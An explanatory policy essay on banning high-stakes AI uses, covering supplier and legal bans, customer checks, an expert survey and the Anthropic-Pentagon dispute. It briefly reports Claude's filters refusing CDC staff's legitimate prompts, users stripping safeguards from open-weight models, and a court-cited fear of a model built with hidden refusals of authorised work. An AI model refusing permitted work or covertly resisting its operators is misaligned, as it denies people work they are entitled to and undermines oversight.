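# Banning high-stakes uses of AI: which harms a ban reduces and why it is hard to enforce

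## What a ban on a use of AI is and how it could reduce harm

A use ban forbids people to use artificial intelligence (AI) for a stated purpose, regardless of what the AI can do. AI companies, legislatures and diplomats have written or proposed such bans for many purposes. The most important ones cover high-stakes uses, in which an error or abuse could cause grave harm, such as running a power grid, treating a patient or helping to make a weapon. There is no agreed definition of "high-stakes".

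A regulator might forbid a power company to let AI control the electricity grid, and forbid everyone else to use AI to attack it. Both rules are use bans meant to prevent a blackout. The regulator can find the power company and revoke its licence, and the company doesn't want a blackout either. But an attacker wants a blackout and is already breaking the law against sabotage, so they have little reason to obey a further rule against using AI.

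A use ban forbids certain purposes but leaves the technology unchanged, while a capability restriction removes or blocks something a model can do, whatever the user's purpose. A company restricts a capability when it keeps virology papers out of a model's training data or switches off the model's web browsing. If it leaves both in place but forbids its customers to design pathogens, it has banned a use. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 76 experts, lists the two as separate measures. In practice, companies mix them. For example, a filter that refuses certain requests is a technical block that helps enforce a rule about purpose.

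### Who writes the rule

An AI company can impose a supplier ban by prohibiting a use in its contract, usage policy or licence. A legislature can pass a statutory ban and have a public authority enforce it. States can agree on a ban by treaty, as they did for chemical weapons in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and each state must then impose it on its own armed forces and firms.

Supplier bans are plentiful. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 AI developers and found 127 distinct prohibitions in them. Misinformation and harassment headed the list, with 26 policies each, while only eight policies dealt with medical advice and seven with weapons. A developer that catches a customer breaking the policy can limit the account or close it, but developers seldom publish anything about how they do this. The law may or may not push them.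 China's interim rules of 2023 oblige providers to warn, restrict or cut off users who do illegal things with generative AI. The EU's AI Act, as Klyman read it, makes developers disclose their policies without making them enforce any. (The Act's "high-risk systems" are something else again: systems that the law allows on condition that they meet safety duties.)

The distinction between operator and attacker appears within a single supplier's rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, forbids using them to help destroy or disrupt power grids, water treatment plants or transport systems. But it lets customers connect Claude to equipment that could injure people, under certain conditions. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must go to a safe state when that person steps in or the connection drops. Limits on things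 such as voltage, pressure or speed must be built into the equipment or into a controller that works independently of the model.

The outright ban applies to saboteurs, who are the least likely to obey it, while people who want AI to control machinery automatically are more likely to obey and only have to meet conditions. Sabotage has no legitimate value, so banning it takes nothing away from honest customers, and the ban gives the company grounds to close an account. Banning automatic control of machinery would sacrifice its legitimate uses.

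### Why the supplier has to know its customer

A rule about an AI system that does one job, such as forecasting tomorrow's demand for electricity, is also a rule about that job. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can draft letters, write control software and explain the wiring of a relay, and nothing in the model marks any of these uses as forbidden. Often nothing in the request does either. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. The person asking could be a criminal or someone whose job is to protect the network, and the supplier often lacks the context to tell which.

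To enforce a use ban on a general-purpose model, a supplier needs to find out who the user is and what they want the model for. Banks have long done similar checks, known as know-your-customer checks. In AI, the term means checking who a customer is and what the service is for before giving them access. Uuk and colleagues include this requirement in their definition: a policy that prohibits high-stakes applications "requires Know-Your-Customer procedures".

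Such checks vary widely in how much they involve. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a light check, in which the user holds up a passport or another government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. This usually takes under five minutes and establishes who the person is, but not what they intend to do with the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders early access to powerful models, describes a much more thorough check. An applicant organisation might have to describe the intended use and name the staff who will have access. The developer would then verify the organisation's legal status, look at its security practices and run background checks on those staff. For the riskiest models, people might have to work at secured terminals inside a controlled building.

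Purpose is still hard to check because a customer can lie about it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that buyers of advanced computing power declare their line of business and intended workloads, and that the provider compare the declaration with official records. A shell company whose paperwork is in order would pass. The paper presents the check as one layer of enforcement, not as the primary safeguard against the people, groups or states most determined to get round a ban.

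Resellers add a further difficulty because the supplier may have no direct contact with the final user. *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI set 20 November 2026 as the date it would start reviewing outside services that connect users directly to its models. Those services must also investigate suspected violations, so OpenAI relies on them for part of the checking.

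All of this assumes a hosted model, which runs on its supplier's computers, so the supplier can monitor use and cut off customers. Even then, monitoring is imperfect. Klyman lists several ways users have bypassed models' safeguards with prompts, and concludes that developers of closed models probably cannot enforce their policies in many cases.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so anyone can download them and then run and alter the model without the supplier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer can then no longer observe what people do with the model or trace an abuse to its source. The developer also can't take the model back. Users have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according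 to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

The developer's only remaining control is a licence, which is weak. Klyman notes that lawyers do not know whether copyright covers model weights. A ban can also rely on intermediaries, the firms that a banned service depends on, such as hosts, search engines, app stores and payment companies. Sites like Hugging Face and GitHub can take down a model that someone has modified for harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, think this is a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though motivated ones can find another copy.

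Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an attacker who switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one loses little ability. Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but Tse and colleagues observe that running and adapting them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the danger among well-resourced groups.

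### Accidents and misuse

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction between malicious use and malfunctions, where a system fails to do what its developer or user intended. A use ban affects malicious use and malfunctions quite differently.

A power company's AI could misread a sensor and open the wrong breaker. A ban prevents this by not letting the AI control breakers. It works even if nobody understands why the model errs, which is useful because errors can have unexpected causes. Tse and colleagues cite research in which developers unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards by adapting it with ordinary, harmless data. When an open-weight model is repaired, the repair reaches only the users who choose to install it.

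The company may still be tempted to break the ban because automatic control saves wages, and an engineer on a night shift might quietly let a chatbot draft the switching plan. Other industries routinely use inspections and fines to deal with this kind of temptation. Klyman expects private firms to comply even with open-weight licences that nobody polices, because breaking them carries legal risk. He adds that most users are not bad actors and have no interest in the forbidden content, but he doubts that a usage policy will change the behaviour of private individuals much.

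With misuse, the people a ban is meant to stop have the strongest reason to get round it. The usual result is displacement, in which the banned activity moves to another tool, supplier or place, or continues in a hidden form. A ban can still deter less determined people and make misuse slower and harder for the rest. Anderljung and Hazell make this case for restricting access to software that could design new toxins. Some rogue actors would train their own, but fewer people would be able to cause harm. The argument is strongest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where even one successful attack would be terrible.

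However, acting early is blunt. Anderljung and Hazell describe a chain that runs from acquiring the means of harm, through the harm itself, to the response afterwards. Police and courts mostly act after the harm, when they know what somebody did. A rule about access restricts people who have not done anything yet, including many more who would never cause harm than who would.

### A rough calculation

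Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between harm prevented and benefit lost the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and write it as the product of two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of good use. The Targetedness Ratio compares a measure's effect on misuse with its effect on good use. Its numerator is the share of misuses the measure catches multiplied by the effect on each one caught. Its denominator is the same product for the good uses caught by mistake. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a result above 1 counts in favour of the measure.

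Their tradeoff covers deliberate misuse only and has no separate term for displacement. A simpler formula, devised here purely as an illustration, has room for accidents and displacement too:

net benefit = H·c·(1−s) − B·b

The table explains the letters and works the sum twice. The numbers are invented.

| | Grid operators | Attackers with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| H: expected harm without the ban | 100 | 100 |
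| c: share of harmful use the ban stops at first | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| s: share of that which returns by another route | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B: value of the good uses | 40 | 40 |
| b: share of that value lost | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harm prevented, H·c·(1−s) | 81 | 6 |
| Benefit lost, B·b | 36 | 36 |
| Net benefit | +45 | −30 |

The benefit lost is 36 in both columns because honest users obey the ban in both cases, even where it does not prevent the harm. A rule that forbade only sabotage would take nothing from them, but a supplier or an inspector cannot see an intention to sabotage. A rule that they can apply has to cover something visible, such as any use of AI to look for flaws in grid control software. Defenders also look for these flaws, and Tse and colleagues count it among the benefits of open-weight models that defenders can run them on their own machines to find vulnerabilities and respond to incidents.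 Under the broad rule, the power company's security staff stop using AI for this work, while the attackers, who have downloaded the same model, carry on.

In the attackers' column, displacement would leave the ban with a net loss even if detection at the start were perfect (c = 1). The ban would prevent 20 units of harm, but its drawbacks would still total 36. If the harm were much larger, with H at 1,000, the original leaky ban would prevent 60 units, for a net gain of 24. This fits Anderljung and Hazell's view that sufficiently large harms can justify restrictions that ordinary ones would not.

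A narrower rule also helps. Anthropic's policy exempts security work authorised by a system's owner, and the company runs a verification programme for people who do such work. If such an exemption cuts b to 0.1, the loss falls to 4 and the ban has a net benefit of 2. But attackers can falsely claim that their work is authorised, so c may fall too, and if it falls below 0.2, the net benefit disappears.

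The formula leaves out the cost of enforcement. It also treats displaced activity as no worse than the original, which can overstate the ban's benefit. A supplier can no longer monitor an attacker who switches from its hosted model to an open-weight one, so the attacker may become harder to stop.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real ban. Five questions give at least a sense of their size:

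1. Whom does the rule bind? A supplier ban reaches that supplier's customers, a statute reaches people and firms within a jurisdiction, and a treaty reaches the states that join it.
2. Can anyone see a breach? A hosted model leaves records with its supplier, and an open-weight model on a private computer leaves none.
3. Who wants to break the ban, and how badly? A firm that would save some money is a different opponent from a group that wants the harm itself.
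4. What do the people who obey give up? This includes the good uses that the rule never meant to touch.
5. Where does the activity go? It may stop. It may also move to another tool, another supplier or another country, or carry on out of sight.

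## What 76 experts expected of such bans

Without measurements of a real ban, we have to rely on what specialists expect one to do. In August 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked specialists to judge 27 measures that suppliers of large general-purpose models could take against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN weapons, and harmful bias and discrimination. Of the 303 people invited, 76 (25%) completed the survey.

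One of the measures was "prohibiting high-stakes applications", by which Uuk and colleagues meant suppliers enforcing use policies that forbid them, including by checking customers. They told respondents to assume that the law required every measure, that suppliers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The experts were therefore judging a legally required supplier ban, not a law addressed directly to hospitals or power companies, or a treaty between states.

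For each risk, respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the measure would effectively reduce it. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". They then chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination, and could explain their answers in writing.

Everyone rated all four risks, whatever their own field. Only eight of the 76 specialised in critical infrastructure and 12 in CBRN risks, so most of the ratings on power grids and pathogens come from people who work on something else. The largest group, 29 people, worked on AI safety. Six respondents (7.9%) came from industry, which had made up 17.2% of those invited. Uuk and colleagues worry that they missed practical knowledge of implementation. This matters for a use ban because the people who run a supplier's customer checks know best what those checks catch. Another 29 people began the survey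 but did not finish it.

### The ratings

The table shows the share of respondents who strongly or somewhat agreed that each measure would reduce each risk. It compares the use ban with the median measure for that risk (14th of 27), capability restrictions, and know-your-customer checks as a separate measure.

| Risk | Use ban | Its rank of 27 | Middle-ranked measure | Capability restrictions | Customer checks alone |
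|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical sectors | 60.5% | 19th | 67.1% | 72.4% | 61.8% |
| CBRN | 55.3% | 24th | 69.7% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Democratic processes | 46.1% | 20th | 51.3% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Bias and discrimination | 40.8% | 21st | 57.9% | 32.9% | 39.5% |

Most respondents thought a ban would help against harm to critical sectors, such as blackouts, and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Fewer than half thought it would help against harm to democracy or bias. The ban's ranks look worse than its percentages because the experts favoured nearly every measure on the list. Five more experts in favour would have moved the ban to the middle of the ranking for critical sectors, and 11 more would have done so for CBRN weapons.

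The CBRN result is the most informative because the ban trails capability restrictions by almost 20 percentage points. Someone who wants to build a weapon can ignore a rule about purpose but cannot use an ability the model lacks. For bias, the ban ranks above capability restrictions. A supplier can at least forbid customers to let the model choose whom to hire, but a developer cannot remove discrimination from a model the way it might remove a skill.

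Customer checks alone scored 69.7% against CBRN risks, while a ban that includes those checks scored 55.3%. Adding a ban should not make the checks less effective unless the ban itself does harm, which some respondents may have believed. It seems more likely that many judged the measure by its name and forgot what its definition included. They had 108 ratings to give, and Uuk and colleagues call the survey long and demanding.

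### Sixth place among the ten best

The ban never ranked higher than 19th when respondents rated it for each risk separately, but 35 of the 76 (46%) put it among their ten best measures. That placed it sixth of 27, ahead of capability restrictions (41%) and customer checks (29%).

Uuk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that experts consider a ban more effective when it is combined with other measures. This is plausible, since a ban can't be enforced until somebody notices a breach, and incident reports and whistleblower protection, which both scored very well, help with that. But the survey didn't test this directly, because no expert rated the ban both with and without other measures. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a later taxonomy of proposed measures, doesn't fill this gap because it leaves out their effectiveness, cost and interactions.

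The other explanation is that people answered a complicated survey inconsistently. The odd scores for customer checks support this, as do the vote counts. If all 76 respondents had picked their ten measures at random, each measure would have appeared on about 28 lists. The ban appeared on 35, but with 27 measures, chance alone would put one or two on at least that many. The middle of the ranking is also crowded, so four fewer votes would have dropped the ban from sixth place into a five-way tie for ninth.

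Another possible explanation is that the agreement scores count weak and strong agreement equally, while a list of ten favours measures that some people feel strongly about. For CBRN risks, 34.2% of respondents strongly agreed that the ban would work, and ranking by strong agreement alone would move it from 24th to 15th. For critical sectors, it would move from 19th to joint 13th. A respondent who thought a ban excellent against sabotage but useless against bias had good reason to include it in a single list covering all four risks. Choosing the ban also brought in the customer checks, leaving room on the list for another measure. Some respondents also said they favoured measures that slow the arrival of powerful AI in society, which a ban on its most consequential uses would do.

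This probably accounts for part of the jump, but not all of it, since 15th and 13th are still well below sixth. AI safety specialists cast 15 of the 35 votes, not much more than their share of the sample, so the support also came from other experts.

Uuk and colleagues left the ban out of the eight measures they recommend to policymakers. Three of those eight appeared on fewer respondents' lists of ten than the ban did: external assessment of testing procedures, thresholds for intolerable risk, and filtering of inputs and outputs. But more than half of the respondents supported each of the eight for all four risks, while the ban fell short of a majority on democracy and bias. That criterion is sensible for choosing general-purpose safeguards, but it excludes any measure that suits only some kinds of harm, so it is a poor way to decide whether to keep AI out of a reactor's control room.

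### What the experts wrote

In their written comments, respondents also thought a ban suited critical infrastructure and CBRN risks but not diffuse harms. A supplier can look for a specific prohibited act, such as a model operating a reactor, but damage to democratic debate builds up from millions of ordinary requests, few of which would break any rule if read alone.

Respondents complained that nobody had clearly defined "high-stakes". This weakens the survey ratings as well as the policy, because two people who gave the same rating may have had different bans in mind, one covering missile guidance and the other covering every use of AI in a hospital. It is also unsettled who should define the term. On the related question of who should set thresholds (the levels of risk or capability at which a developer must take extra precautions or stop), *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*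 (2025) found general agreement that neither companies nor governments should do so alone.

The objection about healthcare was that a ban would deprive patients of the benefits of AI. This loss is part of B·b, the value of good uses lost in the previous section's formula, and the ratings don't include it. Respondents judged whether a measure would reduce a risk, not whether the reduction would justify the losses, so a person could consistently rate a ban on medical AI as highly effective and oppose it. For this reason, Uuk and colleagues warn against reading agreement as endorsement.

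Other respondents doubted that a ban would be effective, citing open-weight models and determined adversaries. These doubts apply most strongly to CBRN weapons, and this may be why the ban did relatively badly there even though commenters thought the area suited to one.

Two of the comments were about side effects. A ban might drive development into obscure areas that are harder for outsiders to watch, and it might lead to laxer standards for uses it doesn't cover. For instance, if a rule forbids AI to diagnose patients, a company could sell a tool that only sorts them by urgency and take the lack of a prohibition as approval. Both harms would fall outside the ban's scope, so a regulator checking compliance would not be looking for them.

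These comments are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because a comment shows that one expert raised a point, not that the other 75 agreed. Uuk and colleagues collected about 120 pages of written answers across all the measures and used Claude Sonnet 3.5, an AI model, to look for patterns and tighten the summaries. People then reviewed the results, but Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that errors may remain.

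### The regulator that respondents had to imagine

Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume a legal duty, good execution and a competent regulator because they wanted opinions on the measures themselves, not guesses about enforcement. This is a reasonable simplification for audits or risk assessments, but it leaves out most of the problem with a use ban, since such bans are weakest in enforcement. The ratings are therefore little help in estimating how many breaches a real authority would catch.

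Respondents did not fully follow the instruction. Several said effectiveness depended on large "ifs" about implementation and verification, and the comments on open-weight models show that some were considering evasion. The scores are therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of either a perfectly enforced ban or an ordinary one. Uuk and colleagues think the survey may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures, and the use ban is an obvious candidate.

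Only 6.0% of answers called the ban "not feasible", compared with 9.3% for customer checks, the highest figure for any measure. (The paper describes these as shares of experts, but 6.0% of 76 is not a whole number of people. They look like shares of all the ratings, four per person.) The ban requires customer checks, so it cannot be more feasible than they are, and 9.3% is the better figure for both. Respondents were to choose "not feasible" if the science or technology was too immature for robust implementation, so even that figure leaves out other obstacles, such as a shortage of inspectors or a supplier's reluctance to lose customers.

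Other experts have been much less confident about the regulator. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in two rounds in mid-2024. One question was about what would keep EU rules on AI workable as the technology changes. Of those who answered, 84% rated adequate resources for the enforcing authorities as important, a higher share than for any of the other five factors offered. They disagreed on whether the European AI Office, which enforces much of the AI Act, would become a powerful enforcement agency. Four in five rejected continued reliance on industry's self-regulation. The panel was small and only a couple of its members came from industry, but it was worried about enforcement, which Uuk and colleagues asked their participants to take for granted.

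The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, later asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world of 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* that the experts disagreed about almost everything but agreed that no one is prepared to govern the AI capabilities that could be coming.

Actual rules also fall short of the assumption. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that about half of the use-based prohibitions in those jurisdictions are in binding law, and that about half specify a way to detect breaches. At most about half can have both, and the share is lower if the two groups only partly overlap. Even a prohibition with both could have a weak regulator.

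### Later ratings

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts estimated the severity of 24 risks over five years, first with business as usual and then with "pragmatic mitigations". The project's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines these as pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. They could include a use ban, but the experts rated risks rather than individual remedies, so the results don't show what a ban would contribute. Even with these mitigations, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, where a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They evidently did not expect such measures to stop everyone who means harm.

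For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) for the research organisation RAND, 16 experts assessed 11 legal and policy approaches, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the same title (2026). Their average effectiveness rating was 3.3 for approaches meant to change the behaviour of AI developers, 3.0 for users without malicious intent and 2.3 for malicious users. These are averages across approaches, not scores for use bans, and the panel was small. Still, we would expect this order if rules work mainly on people willing to follow them. The panel also thought that mandatory measures faced serious political and practical obstacles in the United States, whereas Uuk and colleagues had told their respondents to assume there were no such obstacles.

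## Suppliers' own bans: Anthropic and the Pentagon, Meta and the Llama licence

The 76 experts rated a supplier ban that the law required and a competent regulator oversaw, but real supplier bans are mostly voluntary. The company decides what to forbid, whom to exempt and how hard to look for breaches, and it can change any of these decisions.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid some purposes outright and allow others if a person checks the result. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use". They also ban real-time biometric identification in public places and facial recognition databases built without people's consent.

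Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page by the third-party tracker ConductAtlas. Its weapons ban is more detailed and covers software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". The policy also forbids police and courts to use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or sentence. Google's much shorter *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids tracking people without their consent and disrupting infrastructure, but doesn't mention weapons by name.

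The three companies have similar rules on decisions about individuals. OpenAI forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and lists critical infrastructure, medicine, credit and migration among those areas. Google forbids automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains".

Anthropic goes further and requires the reviewer to have training or experience in the field, a licence if the law requires one, and the authority to change what Claude recommends. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* limited such duties to consumer-facing uses, but they now apply to anyone who uses Claude for these decisions.

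A sensible exception, where the law permits, is that nobody has to review a decision that is wholly favourable to the person concerned. An insurer may therefore let Claude approve a claim by itself but not reject one. The exception removes little protection, because people seldom need protection from a favourable decision, and it still saves much of the labour.

All three companies also reserve the right to make exceptions. OpenAI can exempt partners case by case, and any national security, police or intelligence use needs its approval. Anthropic can tailor its restrictions for government customers. Google can make an exception "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", which could cover almost any use. None of the three policies names a customer that has received an exception.

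### Enforcement on a hosted model

The quickest check is a classifier, a program that scores requests or answers for signs of a forbidden use and can block an answer before the user sees it. Anthropic says a block does not by itself mean the user broke the policy, because classifiers also catch legitimate work.

Suppliers can also review accounts, which is slower. In its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google says it uses automated systems and human reviewers to find suspicious activity. It notifies users when it confirms a violation. Repeat offenders may lose access to its AI products or have their whole Google account restricted, but they can appeal. Anthropic can warn customers, or slow, suspend or end their access.

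These checks work best when the forbidden purpose shows in the request, as it might when someone asks for help writing malware. They can't do much to enforce the conditions that require human review. A lender that asks a model to rank loan applicants leaves the same record with the supplier whether or not a loan officer later reads the ranking. The supplier has to rely on the customer's contractual promise, and on a complaint or lawsuit to reveal that the customer broke it.

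A supplier can also ask about the intended use before it gives access. OpenAI used to make developers register their applications. According to the changelog in its usage policies, it dropped this requirement on 9 November 2022 and switched to monitoring for violations. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and reviewing every use by hand would have been unworkable at that scale. The latest version of the policies requires prior approval again, but only for national security and law enforcement customers and for services that resell direct access to the models. These customers are few enough to check individually.

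Filters can block honest users. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the staff's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this. A public health agency can get a supplier to adjust its safeguards, but a small laboratory with the same problem might give up.

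### Anthropic's two conditions

The same court order gives the fullest account of the best-known dispute over a supplier's ban. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version named Claude Gov. Anthropic loosened its policy for this work to allow foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. It kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without a human deciding to.

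The Pentagon didn't object to these bans at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

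On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court noticed that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

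Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

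On the morning of 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, was still negotiating. He emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here". A day later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, but it also affected civilian agencies that used Claude, or wanted to, for other work. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise it.

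### What Anthropic could see and stop

Unlike the hosted models discussed so far, Claude Gov ran on systems that its supplier did not control. Anthropic delivered the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and, according to the California court, could not then read the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

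If an official had used Claude to sift through millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would have learned of it only if somebody revealed it. An Anthropic executive once asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael cited this as evidence of hostility. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and the court found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. The dispute was over whether the contract should include the bans, and nobody in the case accused the Pentagon of breaking either one.

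The Pentagon said it was worried that Anthropic had too much control. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The California court found nothing to support this. A deployed Claude model doesn't change until a new version replaces it completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

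An appeals court in Washington took the fear more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A company designs a model before delivering it, so Anthropic's lack of access afterwards doesn't fully answer this concern. The Pentagon's own testing might answer it, if the testing is good enough to find a hidden refusal.

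This is awkward for any supplier that wants to enforce a ban on a military customer. The customer can easily break a promise in a contract without being noticed. A model that refuses forbidden tasks enforces the ban much better, but it looks to the customer like sabotage. In June a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without prior approval, a model that troops depend on (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

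### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in the California case. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also held that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to the newsletter article *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

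The Washington case, before the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, concerned a 2018 procurement security law. In April the court declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it heard the case. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in the Clearinghouse litigation database, records that Anthropic had submitted evidence that contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars could be cancelled. The judges weighed this against the military's need for AI during an active conflict and called the company's financial risk "relatively contained".

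On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a security risk under the 2018 law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In Constantin's summary, her view was that the law was written with hostile states in mind, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

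The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, even though Anthropic won in California. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the ruling troubling because it widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

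Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, the petition was still pending and the exclusion still in force.

### Who should decide what the military does with AI

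The government's argument is about democratic authority. In its view, a company's terms of service should not forbid a use that Congress and the courts allow. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a more practical argument. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a military that depends on a supplier needs to know it can use the product for anything lawful.

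Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help move the work to another supplier. It defended its two bans on different grounds. For autonomous weapons, it said Claude was not reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave". This resembles a manufacturer's warning about the limits of its product, which the maker often knows best. Such a warning should lapse once the product improves.

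The surveillance ban is harder to defend as a technical warning. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which amounts to saying that the law permits too much. The government's objection is stronger here, because nobody elected Anthropic to fill gaps in the law. But a refusal to sell doesn't stop Congress from allowing such surveillance or another company from supplying it. It would amount to a veto only if the government had no other supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from.

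Control during an operation would be different. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policies. But an emergency exception that depends on a phone call is a poor design for a military contract, because an officer understandably wouldn't want to call a software company in the middle of an attack.

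OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. It says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These sound very close to Anthropic's, but the contract wording OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". The clause on autonomous weapons applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It therefore forbids what the government already forbids itself to do, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even where law and policy allowed the use.

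OpenAI nevertheless claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It criticises other companies for relying mainly on usage policies, and the criticism is fair, given how little Anthropic could see of how its models were used. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's extra "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. OpenAI writes in its principles for national security work that it "is not the right institution to oversee government use of AI."

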